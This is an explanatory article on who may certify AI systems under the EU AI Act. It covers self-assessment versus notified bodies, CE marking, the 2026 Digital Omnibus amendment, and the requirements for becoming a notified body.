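# Who is entitled to certify AI systems as compliant or safe

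## What does it mean to certify a product?

Product certification is a written statement, by an organisation independent of the maker, that a product meets a stated set of requirements. It is one form of conformity assessment, which means showing whether a product, process, service or organisation meets specified requirements. European product law has relied on conformity assessment for decades, for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act, a European Union regulation in force since August 2024, extended the method to artificial intelligence. Under the Act, only certain organisations can issue a certificate that affects whether a company may sell an AI system, although anyone can write one.

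Suppose that in 2028 a company sells face-recognition software that picks banned supporters out of a stadium crowd, and the buyer receives three documents with it. The first is a declaration of conformity, which the company itself signed. The second is a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to perform assessments that EU law requires and has notified to the European Commission. The third is from a university laboratory, which calls it a "safety certificate".

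The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Here the provider is the company. *Article 47* requires the provider to draw up a declaration that each high-risk system, meaning one subject to the Act's full product requirements, meets those requirements. The provider must keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. Under Annex V, the declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. By drawing it up, the provider both claims that the system complies and takes on legal responsibility for its compliance.

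The notified body vouches for less than the provider does. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, explain that for biometric systems of this kind the notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system. That system is the provider's documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. By issuing a certificate, the notified body attests that it found the Act's requirements met. It is responsible for its own examination, but the provider still has to sign the declaration and remains responsible for the product.

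The meaning of the university's certificate depends on what its laboratory chose to test and by which criteria. The laboratory may have tried the software on floodlit crowds in the rain and learned more about the software's errors than the notified body did, but its certificate has no role in the assessment that the Act requires. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance for businesses warns of "voluntary certificates" that lack legal recognition, and adds that some organisations issue them without testing the product or outside their area of competence. A careful laboratory's findings may be true and useful even without legal recognition. But the company could sell its software without the university's certificate, whereas it would need the notified body's certificate if the law required a notified body for this system.

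### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Article 3 describes a conformity assessment body as one that performs third-party assessment, "including testing, certification and inspection", but does not define those three words. People in the trade use them in fairly settled senses. Testing means determining some characteristic of a product by a set procedure, for example running the stadium software on 10,000 photographs and counting the false matches. Inspection means examining the product and judging, partly on professional experience, whether it meets the requirements. An inspector might check in the control room whether stewards can overrule an alert in practice. Certification is the attestation that follows such work, in which a third party decides that the requirements are met and puts its name to that decision. A test report that gives a false-match rate is therefore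 not a certificate, because somebody still has to decide whether the rate is good enough.

The "party" in these phrases refers to the assessor's interest in the product. In first-party assessment, the provider checks its own system, which the AI Act calls "internal control" and most people call self-assessment. In second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest checks the system, as when the stadium operator tries out the software before buying it. A third party has neither the provider's interest nor the user's. The notified body and the university laboratory can both be third parties, so independence alone cannot explain why the law treats their certificates differently. However, notified bodies are often private firms under contract to the providers they assess, and Jacobs and colleagues note that several scholars have criticised the Act on this ground.

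Accreditation and notification apply to the assessor, not the product. In accreditation, a national accreditation body formally attests that a conformity assessment body is competent for a defined activity, such as testing medical software. A seller who advertises an "accredited AI system" has confused the product with its assessor. The *Notification* guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes notification as a government's official message to the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated a body. A body that is accredited but not notified may be competent, but it has no power to perform the assessments that the AI Act reserves for notified bodies.

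### Where the authority comes from

A notified body gets its authority from the state. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses candidate bodies, designates those that qualify, notifies them to the Commission and monitors them afterwards. Each also has a single national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private assessment bodies. The notified body assesses the provider's system, and the provider then signs the declaration and puts the system on sale. After that, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on the market, can demand the paperwork and order corrections.

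Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for example, already notifies assessment bodies under the EU's radio equipment law, and it will do the same under the AI Act for AI in radio equipment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers assess their own systems, so the agency's guidance is too broad in requiring a notified body to take part whenever an AI system is high-risk.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, restates the rule that only designated bodies may carry out the Act's third-party assessments, and only for the types of AI system that their designation covers. It adds a list of codes for those types. A body that wanted to assess the stadium software would need the code for remote biometric identification, which authorities can combine with a second code for systems that process images and video. A designation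 for medical devices or a high reputation in computer vision would not be a substitute.

The 2026 amendment also made the Commission responsible for third-party assessments of some high-risk systems. The AI Office, the Commission's office for supervising general-purpose models and certain AI systems, now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and bill the provider, so the same engineers may examine the system as before.

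### The New Legislative Framework and the CE marking

These arrangements come from the New Legislative Framework of 2008, a general scheme for EU product law. Its two main parts are a regulation, which covers accreditation and market surveillance, and a decision, which serves as a template for individual product laws. The decision contains common definitions, common duties for companies and eight assessment procedures, lettered A to H, from which legislators can choose.

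Under this framework, legislators set *essential requirements* in general terms, and standards organisations work out the technical detail. The AI Act, for instance, obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, govern their data and make human oversight possible. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but does not specify how many innocent spectators per thousand the stadium software may flag. A harmonised standard, which is a European standard drafted at the Commission's request to support an EU law, can supply methods and criteria for such things. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though this presumption can be rebutted. Use of these standards is voluntary, as Belgium's economy ministry, FPS Economy, points out. A company may meet the essential requirements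 in some other way, and it remains responsible for the result in either case.

The Commission fitted AI into this scheme to spare manufacturers a second assessment, since many AI systems sit inside products that already go through one. A medical device with AI in it therefore follows the medical-device procedure, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures designed for other products always suit AI-specific risks. The framework may change. The Commission announced a review of it in its 2026 work programme, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) briefed members of the Parliament on the options in June.

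The CE marking, the two letters found on toys, phones and chargers, is the visible sign of the whole process. The AI provider affixes it, as the manufacturer does under other product laws. No central EU body grants permission to use it, and the marking itself is free, although the assessment behind it may be expensive. For AI that customers access only digitally, *Article 48* provides for a digital marking, which users must be able to find easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the letters, and only this part of the marking shows buyers that an outsider was involved.

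Under European Union guidance, a manufacturer that puts the CE marking on a product declares that the product complied with EU rules on the day it went on sale. FPS Economy calls the marking proof that a product has gone through the relevant assessment procedure, but "proof" is a strong word for something manufacturers apply to their own goods. The marking is not a government approval, because usually no authority has examined the product beforehand. It doesn't rank quality either, since a mediocre product and an excellent one carry the same marking if both meet the requirements. Companies are forbidden to use it on products for which no EU law requires it, so the maker of an ordinary spam filter cannot add it to reassure customers.

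The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) concluded that consumers cannot assume a product is safe just because it carries the CE mark. On average, about 800 products a year that fell under the CE system had to be withdrawn from the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. These withdrawals show that dangerous goods get through, but the count is not a failure rate, because vastly more products than that go on sale. The audit also predates the AI Act.

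### Compliant is not the same as safe

A product is compliant if it meets stated legal requirements, and safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. The requirements exist to make harm less likely, so compliance and safety usually go together, but the AI Act provides for cases in which a product has one without the other.

Under *Article 82*, a market surveillance authority that finds a high-risk system meets every requirement but still poses a risk must order the provider, or another company responsible, to remove that risk. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, and neither a declaration nor a notified body's certificate is a defence against such an order. This could happen with software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the Act treats as high-risk. Its provider might have managed the foreseeable risks, tested the software on good data, kept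 the logs and given dispatchers a way to overrule it. If a new illness then spread whose early symptoms sounded harmless over the telephone, the software could still keep putting those callers at the back of the queue.

Suppose the software ranks calls well and has never hurt anyone, but the provider forgot to enter it in the EU database of high-risk systems. This is non-compliance under *Article 83*, as are faults such as a missing CE marking, an incorrect declaration or unavailable technical documentation. The authority needs no evidence of danger to set the provider a deadline for fixing the fault. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict the system, ban it or have it taken off the market.

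Article 3 of the Act defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in one particular section of the Act. A notified body that has done the assessment properly can attest that the stadium software met those requirements at the time. If it said the software was safe, it would be offering an opinion beyond its legal task, much as the university did with its "safety certificate".

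### Which AI systems the Act covers, and from when

Most AI systems never need a conformity assessment under the Act. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe four categories. The Act bans some practices, such as using AI to detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems must meet the full product requirements and pass a conformity assessment. A third category carries transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no requirements for the rest. An estimate from the time of the Commission's 2021 proposal, before chatbots came into mass use, put this last group at 85% of AI systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' systems.

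One way a system can become high-risk is through its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a system with a listed use may make the initial judgement that it is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement before selling the system.

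The second way is through existing product law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and that law already requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that this test is based on the danger of the product and may miss dangers specific to the AI inside it. For one group of Annex I products, including cars and aircraft, the AI requirements are to be set in the sector's own legislation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into that group.

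The product requirements for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. Parliament and Council said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so member states can appoint assessors well before any provider is obliged to use one.

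Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without a conformity assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A privately run stadium could therefore legally buy face-recognition software in 2029 with neither a declaration nor a notified body's certificate under the AI Act, if the same model was already on sale in November 2027.

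## Which AI systems can providers assess themselves, and which need an outside body?

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who must assess a high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. The choice of assessor depends on the system's category, and only loosely on how much harm the system could do. Providers assess most of the sensitive uses in Annex III themselves, including software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls. Biometric systems need assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt where those standards are missing or inadequate. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the law governing that product.

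Five examples show how the rules work out:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Nobody, because the Act requires no conformity assessment | Not applicable |
| CV-screening tool | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification for a private buyer | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
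| Software that detects strokes in brain scans | A notified body, under the medical-device procedure with AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric identification from a company that also built the underlying general-purpose model | A notified body acting for the Commission, with the same exception for standards | 2 December 2027 |

### Classification comes first

A chatbot that answers a shop's customers about deliveries and refunds needs no conformity assessment, because Annex III does not list that use and the chatbot is not part of a regulated product. Its provider must still tell customers that they are dealing with a machine and add a machine-readable mark to the chatbot's text showing that AI generated it. If the chatbot was on the market before 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave its provider until 2 December 2026 to add the mark.

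A system's category depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification, providers must determine the category before sale, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Under the drafts, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that together influence a decision about a person. Nor can it avoid the category by leaving the final decision to a human, since human oversight is itself required for high-risk systems. If the provider of the chatbot also marketed it for interviewing and scoring job applicants, the provider would have to treat it as high-risk.

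The most consequential self-assessment in the Act may be a provider's judgement that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, because if that judgement is wrong, the system goes on sale without a conformity assessment. The provider must enter the system in the EU database and name the legal condition it relies on. The original Act also required a short summary of the provider's reasons, but the 2026 amendment removed that requirement. A rejected job applicant could therefore find out that a provider had claimed the exception, but not its reasons. National authorities can still ask for the provider's full written assessment.

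### Most Annex III uses: the provider alone

Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, providers must themselves assess systems covered by points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which are those used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus did not change Article 43(2).

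A company that sells CV-screening software therefore checks its own product. It signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system, and no outsider has to examine the software first. The same is true of software that grades exams, prices life insurance, estimates whether a suspect will reoffend or helps officials examine asylum claims.

The company could not get a notified body's certificate for its CV tool under the AI Act. The amendment lists designation codes, which define what each notified body may assess. There are codes for biometric systems and for AI in regulated products, but none for recruitment or any other use in points 2 to 8. A firm that happens to be a notified body may still examine the tool for a fee, but its certificate would be private and would have no role in the legally required assessment.

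### Biometric systems: a notified body unless standards cover everything

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, categorisation of people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone, does not count as remote identification.

Stadium software that picks banned supporters out of a crowd counts as a high-risk biometric system under the EU AI Act. Its provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has followed a standard only in part, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. For example, a provider that followed the standards on data and logging but tested accuracy by its own method would need a notified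 body. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

In July 2026, providers of biometric systems could not yet use the self-assessment option. Jacobs and colleagues described the standards that the Commission had requested for the Act as still pending, and the European Parliament and Council noted that common specifications were also delayed. Until cited standards or common specifications cover all the product requirements, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body. Citing EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, would not be enough, because it does not settle, for example, how accurate the stadium software must be. A provider preparing for December 2027 should check the Official Journal for citations, but it would be prudent to plan for an outside assessment.

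If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority responsible for those uses acts as the notified body, and the provider cannot choose another. For systems meant for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes this role. This keeps private firms out of the assessment of sensitive police systems, but an authority may later have to investigate a system it approved. The rule applies only to biometrics. A tool that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend falls under point 6 of Annex III, so its provider assesses it alone, even though the police will use it.

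Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may also allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the product requirements. In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities may start using the system and ask for permission during or after use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

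### What the two procedures involve

Annex VI sets out self-assessment, and Annex VII sets out assessment by a notified body:

| Step | Self-assessment (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies that it meets Article 17. | The notified body assesses it against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision. |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it to judge whether the AI system meets the product requirements. | The notified body examines it, and can demand more evidence or further tests. |
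| Data and model | The procedure has no separate step. | The notified body gets access to the data sets where relevant, and to the trained model as a last resort. |
| Development and monitoring | The provider verifies that both match the documentation. | The notified body covers both when it assesses the quality management system. |
| Result | The provider signs the declaration. | The notified body issues or refuses a certificate. With a certificate, the provider can sign the declaration. |
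| After sale | The procedure includes no outside audits. | The notified body audits the quality management system periodically, and may retest the AI system. |

Both procedures start from the technical documentation, which describes the system's design, data and risk management and includes signed test reports. In self-assessment, the provider reviews this file against the Act.

A notified body reviews the same file, but it has to test the software itself only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed, and it must give reasons for its request. A buyer who sees a notified body's number beside the CE marking therefore cannot tell whether anyone outside the company has run the software.

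If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. The provider cannot easily shop around for a more lenient body, because it must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Providers can appeal against a notified body's decision.

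A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in an Annex I product, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. While the certificate is valid, the notified body's auditors can enter the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. If they find the system no longer meets the requirements, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem in time. A provider that assesses its own system must also monitor it after sale, but no outsider routinely checks that the provider does so.

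### Declaration, marking, registration and later changes

Both procedures end with the provider's declaration of conformity. If a notified body took part, the declaration must name it and identify its certificate. If several EU laws require a declaration for the same system, the provider writes a single one covering them all. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data-protection law, although neither Annex VI nor Annex VII includes a check for this.

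The provider then affixes the CE marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number must also appear in any advertisement that says the system meets the requirements for CE marking. An advertisement that mentions the marking but gives no number suggests that the provider assessed the system itself.

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must register itself and the system in the EU database, and upload the declaration and any notified body's certificate. A buyer can use the database to check a supplier's claims. But biometric, police and migration systems for law enforcement and border control go into a section closed to the public, and critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers. Providers do not have to register systems that are high-risk only because they belong to an Annex I product.

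A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the customer who already uses it. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for every change, as long as the provider specified the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, retraining a CV-screening tool every three months within stated accuracy limits, as the provider had planned, would not count as a substantial modification, but extending the tool to judge applicants' video interviews probably would. In self-assessment, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. If a notified body issued the certificate, that body decides whether a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

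### AI inside regulated products

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, AI requirements are left to the sector's own legislation.

Software that detects strokes in brain scans is a medical device. Jacobs and colleagues note that EU law puts diagnostic software in class III, the highest risk class, if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. The manufacturer of a standard class III device must have a notified body either assess its quality management system and technical documentation, or examine a sample of the device and then verify that the products conform.

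The amended Article 43(3) keeps these medical-device routes and adds the AI Act's product requirements to them. It also adds an assessment of the AI quality management system, which the manufacturer may include in its existing quality management system for medical devices. The notified body gains the Annex VII powers to examine data sets, demand tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. Bodies already notified for medical devices may do the AI part of the assessment for a transitional period if they meet certain conditions.

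Some systems fall under both annexes. Software that decides which hospital patients to treat first falls under Annex III, so its provider would normally assess it without an outside body. If the software is also a medical device, the medical-device procedure applies instead, which may well require a notified body.

Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A toy maker that applies the toy standards can check its own toys, while one that does not must have a notified body examine the type. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still check it only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover every product requirement in the AI Act. The amendment adds that an AI safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use outside assessment, but this will make little practical difference until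 the AI standards exist.

Article 43(3) also leaves unclear who assesses the quality management system when a manufacturer lawfully uses the exemption from outside assessment. It requires this assessment under Annex VII, which gives the task to a notified body. Presumably the manufacturer performs it in that case, since the exemption would otherwise achieve very little.

The amendment moved machinery out of this scheme and into Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now write corresponding AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's product requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment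 for machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, and the amendment did not change that rule.

The Commission may also limit the AI Act's requirements for products that stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and which AI Act duties it will limit as a result. The European Parliament and Council ruled out lowering the overall level of protection, but they allowed the Commission to limit the duty to have a quality management system.

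### When the Commission takes charge

Suppose the developer of a general-purpose model uses it to build a face-identification system, and sells the system to casinos that want to recognise banned gamblers. Because the same company made both the model and the system, the new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires.

The company therefore applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body and can take it back at once if the body does it badly. The company still pays the notified body but apparently no longer chooses it. This should weaken the commercial tie that critics of notified bodies object to, though it does not remove it.

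When one company builds both the model and the system, only biometric systems can need an assessment arranged by the Commission under Article 75(1e). The AI Office's remit over such companies excludes AI in Annex I products. A CV-screening tool would come under the AI Office's supervision, but the company would assess it itself. The company could also assess a biometric system itself if it had fully applied standards covering all the requirements. The AI Office's separate remit over AI in very large online platforms and search engines does not contain the same exclusions.

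### Do the product rules leave gaps?

Jacobs and colleagues published their criticism of these routes in July 2026. They worked from the Commission's proposal for the amendment, not the final text, which addresses some of their points.

Their most serious objection is to the rule that AI in an Annex I product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws predate the AI Act and were written without considering how AI might increase a product's dangers or create new ones. A product can therefore contain an AI safety component and still fall outside the high-risk category and its requirements.

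The starkest example Jacobs and colleagues give is custom-made medical devices. Medical-device law exempts all of these except class III implants from assessment by a notified body, so custom-made diagnostic software needs no outside assessment even if it could cause a death. Because outside assessment is not mandatory, the AI in that software is not high-risk under Annex I either. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that legislators did not intend this gap and call for an urgent correction. Medical-device law still applies to the software, but it was not written to address risks specific to AI.

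The final amendment does not close this gap for custom-made devices. If anything, it narrows the test, because AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The amendment also keeps the condition that the product must need an outside assessment, and makes it slightly harder to meet, because an assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, no longer counts. That change is reasonable in itself, since a radio test does not show whether a product might injure its user.

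A related problem was whether AI counts as high-risk when it is part of a product whose maker can avoid outside assessment by following standards. On a strict reading it does not, because the law does not require outside assessment of such a product. Jacobs and colleagues argue against this reading because Article 43(3) sets conditions for avoiding outside assessment when a product contains high-risk AI, and those conditions would never apply. The final text supports their view, since its recitals discuss manufacturers who rely on standards for products with an embedded high-risk system, which makes sense only if such products can contain one.

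They also objected that some product procedures did not cover the quality management system. Under the original Act, a notified body could examine a sample product without looking at how the company handled changes and faults. They consider this inadequate for AI that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, since a single inspection cannot establish how the system will behave a year later.

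The Commission's proposal would have added an examination of the quality management system but removed the notified body's duty to examine the AI system's technical documentation. Under some product laws, the body could then have approved the company's procedures without assessing the AI system. The European Parliament and Council instead required both examinations in the final Article 43(3), as well as periodic audits after sale. The amendment largely answers the criticism on this point, although the Commission could still limit some of the quality-management duties for particular products.

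The amendment did not address their concern about self-assessment under Annex III. The provider of a CV-screening tool checks its own quality management system before sale, and the procedure does not include periodic audits like those a notified body carries out. Jacobs and colleagues point out that feedback from users can make an AI system more biased over time. A one-off check by the provider would not reveal this, so detecting it depends largely on whether the provider monitors the tool properly once employers are using it.

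### The case for self-assessment

The main argument for self-assessment is cost. Jacobs and colleagues report that the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, advises legislators to choose the least onerous procedure that suits the product and its hazards. A provider must pay a notified body to study a system that the provider's own engineers already know well. This expense is hardest on small companies, so the Act requires lower assessment fees for them.

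Assessors may also be scarce. The 2026 amendment refers to delays in setting up the national framework for conformity assessment, even though the Act requires notified bodies for relatively few kinds of system. If every recruitment tool, exam-grading program and credit-scoring system needed a certificate by December 2027, queues could keep good products off the market.

Authorities still oversee providers that assess their own systems. These providers must report serious incidents, and a market surveillance authority can demand their documentation and order them to correct a system or withdraw it from sale. Member states can fine providers that break the rules. An authority can also act on how a system has performed in use, which no assessor can know before sale.

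However, this last argument depends on authorities being ready to act, and one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules was that those authorities were set up late. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm. An applicant rejected by a biased CV tool may never suspect the software, whereas a patient injured by a faulty device will probably complain.

The Commission can require outside assessment for more AI systems without new legislation from Parliament and Council. Article 43(6) empowers it to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has limited the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it worked badly.

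## How does an organisation become a notified body for AI?

To become a notified body, an organisation applies to the notifying authority of its home country in the EU. It must prove that it is competent and independent of the companies whose systems it will assess. The Commission and the other member states then have a short period to object. Universities and commercial testing firms may both apply, but a laboratory that also builds high-risk AI or advises companies that build it would have to reorganise first. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but probably very few organisations, and perhaps none, had completed the process by December 2026.

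### From application to listing

A testing company that wants to assess biometric systems such as the stadium software must describe in its application the assessments it intends to perform, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI system it claims to understand. Article 29, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the company to attach an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must send other documents showing that it meets the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31.

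The notifying authority then examines the company, or the member state can give this task to the national accreditation body. The officials who decide on the notification must not have carried out the examination. The authority also may not sell assessments or consultancy, since it would then be judging its own competitors.

If the company passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool that the Commission runs. They have two weeks to object if the company has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not. The company may not work as a notified body until that period has passed without objections. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the member state and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. Article 30 sets no deadline for that decision.

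The Commission gives each notified body an identification number and lists the body and its notified activities in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies under EU product laws. A body keeps the same number under every law, so a firm that already certifies lifts would use its existing number for AI. The number beside a CE marking therefore doesn't show whether the body is designated for AI, and a buyer would need to check the body's entry in NANDO.

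### What the applicant must prove

The European Commission's *Article 31*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out the requirements. The applicant must have legal personality under the law of a member state, so that it can sign contracts and answer for its work in its own name. It must also be independent of the provider, of any other company with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. A body with ties to a competitor might judge the product too harshly or use the assessment to learn how it works.

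A notified body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using any high-risk AI systems, including systems the body does not assess. They also may not represent companies that do these things, and they must avoid any work, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independence of judgement as assessors. The body may still use assessed high-risk systems that it needs for its own operations, and its staff may use such systems for personal purposes.

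A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available who have experience with the relevant types of AI, with data and with the Act's product requirements. It may subcontract part of an assessment if the provider agrees, but it must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the subcontractor's work and remains fully responsible for the result.

A notified body's staff are bound by professional secrecy towards everyone except the notifying authority, unless the law requires disclosure. The body must carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or performs the assessment itself. It must also meet requirements on cybersecurity, internal quality management and keeping up with standards, and take part in a group in which notified bodies coordinate their work.

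### Could a university laboratory qualify?

Article 31 does not exclude universities. But the laboratory that tested the stadium software would fail several of these requirements in its current form if it also builds high-risk AI or advises companies on it.

A university laboratory usually has no legal personality of its own, so the applicant would be the university. The independence test would then cover the whole university. If the admissions office ranks prospective students with AI, or the computer science department is developing an exam-grading tool for schools, the university is arguably using or developing high-risk systems. The exception for a body's own operations might cover the admissions software but would not cover the grading tool.

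A separate company or foundation, with its own managers, staff and accounts, would be a cleaner solution. The university could probably own it, but the university's other investments might then create a conflict of interest. If the university also held a large stake in a spin-off that sells face recognition, the new body would share an owner with a competitor of every other face-recognition provider. The body might have to avoid assessing biometric systems, or the university might have to sell its stake. Article 31 does not specify how much shared ownership is too much, so the notifying authority would have to judge.

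The assessors would have to give up some of their other work. They could not help a start-up design a CV-screening tool while also assessing another company's biometric software, even if the two companies were unconnected. They would also have to stop selling providers advice on how to pass an assessment. They could probably still do basic research into why face recognition fails in heavy rain, because that isn't designing a high-risk system, but perhaps not if a provider had commissioned the research to improve its product.

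The new body would need lawyers and administrators as well as computer scientists, and it could not easily promise permanent expertise if it relied on doctoral students and short grants. It would also need liability insurance, although a member state might assume liability for a body run by a public university.

Secrecy may be the hardest change for academics, because they could not simply publish what they found during an assessment. If a laboratory found an alarming error rate in a provider's software, it would have to refuse the certificate, tell the notifying authority and the other notified bodies that it had done so, and otherwise keep the finding confidential.

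Subcontractors must also meet the independence rules, because Article 33 requires a notified body to ensure that its subcontractors comply with Article 31. Subcontracting would suit a laboratory that is independent but too small or specialised to run a whole assessment, such as one that only measures how accurately software recognises faces.

### Accreditation and the four standards

Applicants usually prove their competence through accreditation. The national accreditation body checks the applicant against an international standard for its kind of work. If the EU has cited that standard in the Official Journal, an applicant that meets it is presumed under Article 32 to meet the parts of Article 31 that the standard covers.

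Accreditation is optional. An applicant without it has to assemble its own evidence, and the notifying authority must show the Commission and the other member states that the applicant is competent and will be monitored regularly. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for an accreditation body and so might be expected to favour accreditation, call it the preferred method. The Act's shorter objection period for accredited applicants supports their view.

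Four standards matter most for AI, each written for a different kind of assessor:

| Standard | Who it is for | What such an assessor could do with the stadium software |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Review the evidence about the software and decide whether to certify it |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Audit how the provider develops, tests and monitors its software |
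| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the software in use and judge whether it meets the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure how often it flags the wrong person |

A university laboratory would most likely be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. This would show that its measurements are reliable, but not that it can audit a company or decide whether to certify a product.

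European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that follow Annex VII, the notified-body procedure for biometric systems. Jacobs and colleagues report that it does so because the notified body must examine the technical documentation of a particular AI system, which is product certification. Annex VII also includes an audit of the provider's quality management system, which on its own would suggest ISO/IEC 17021-1. A body that could only audit management systems might confirm that the stadium software's provider has a sound procedure for testing accuracy, but it could not judge whether the software is accurate enough.

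The recommendation is not binding. Neither the EU nor any member state had prescribed a standard for Annex VII when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, so a notifying authority could accept a standard other than the recommended one.

For AI inside regulated products, the recommended standard depends on the assessment procedure in the law covering the product. It is usually ISO/IEC 17065 again. The association recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 in several cases where the assessor approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, which is an option for some boats and radio equipment. In those cases, it adds that the auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

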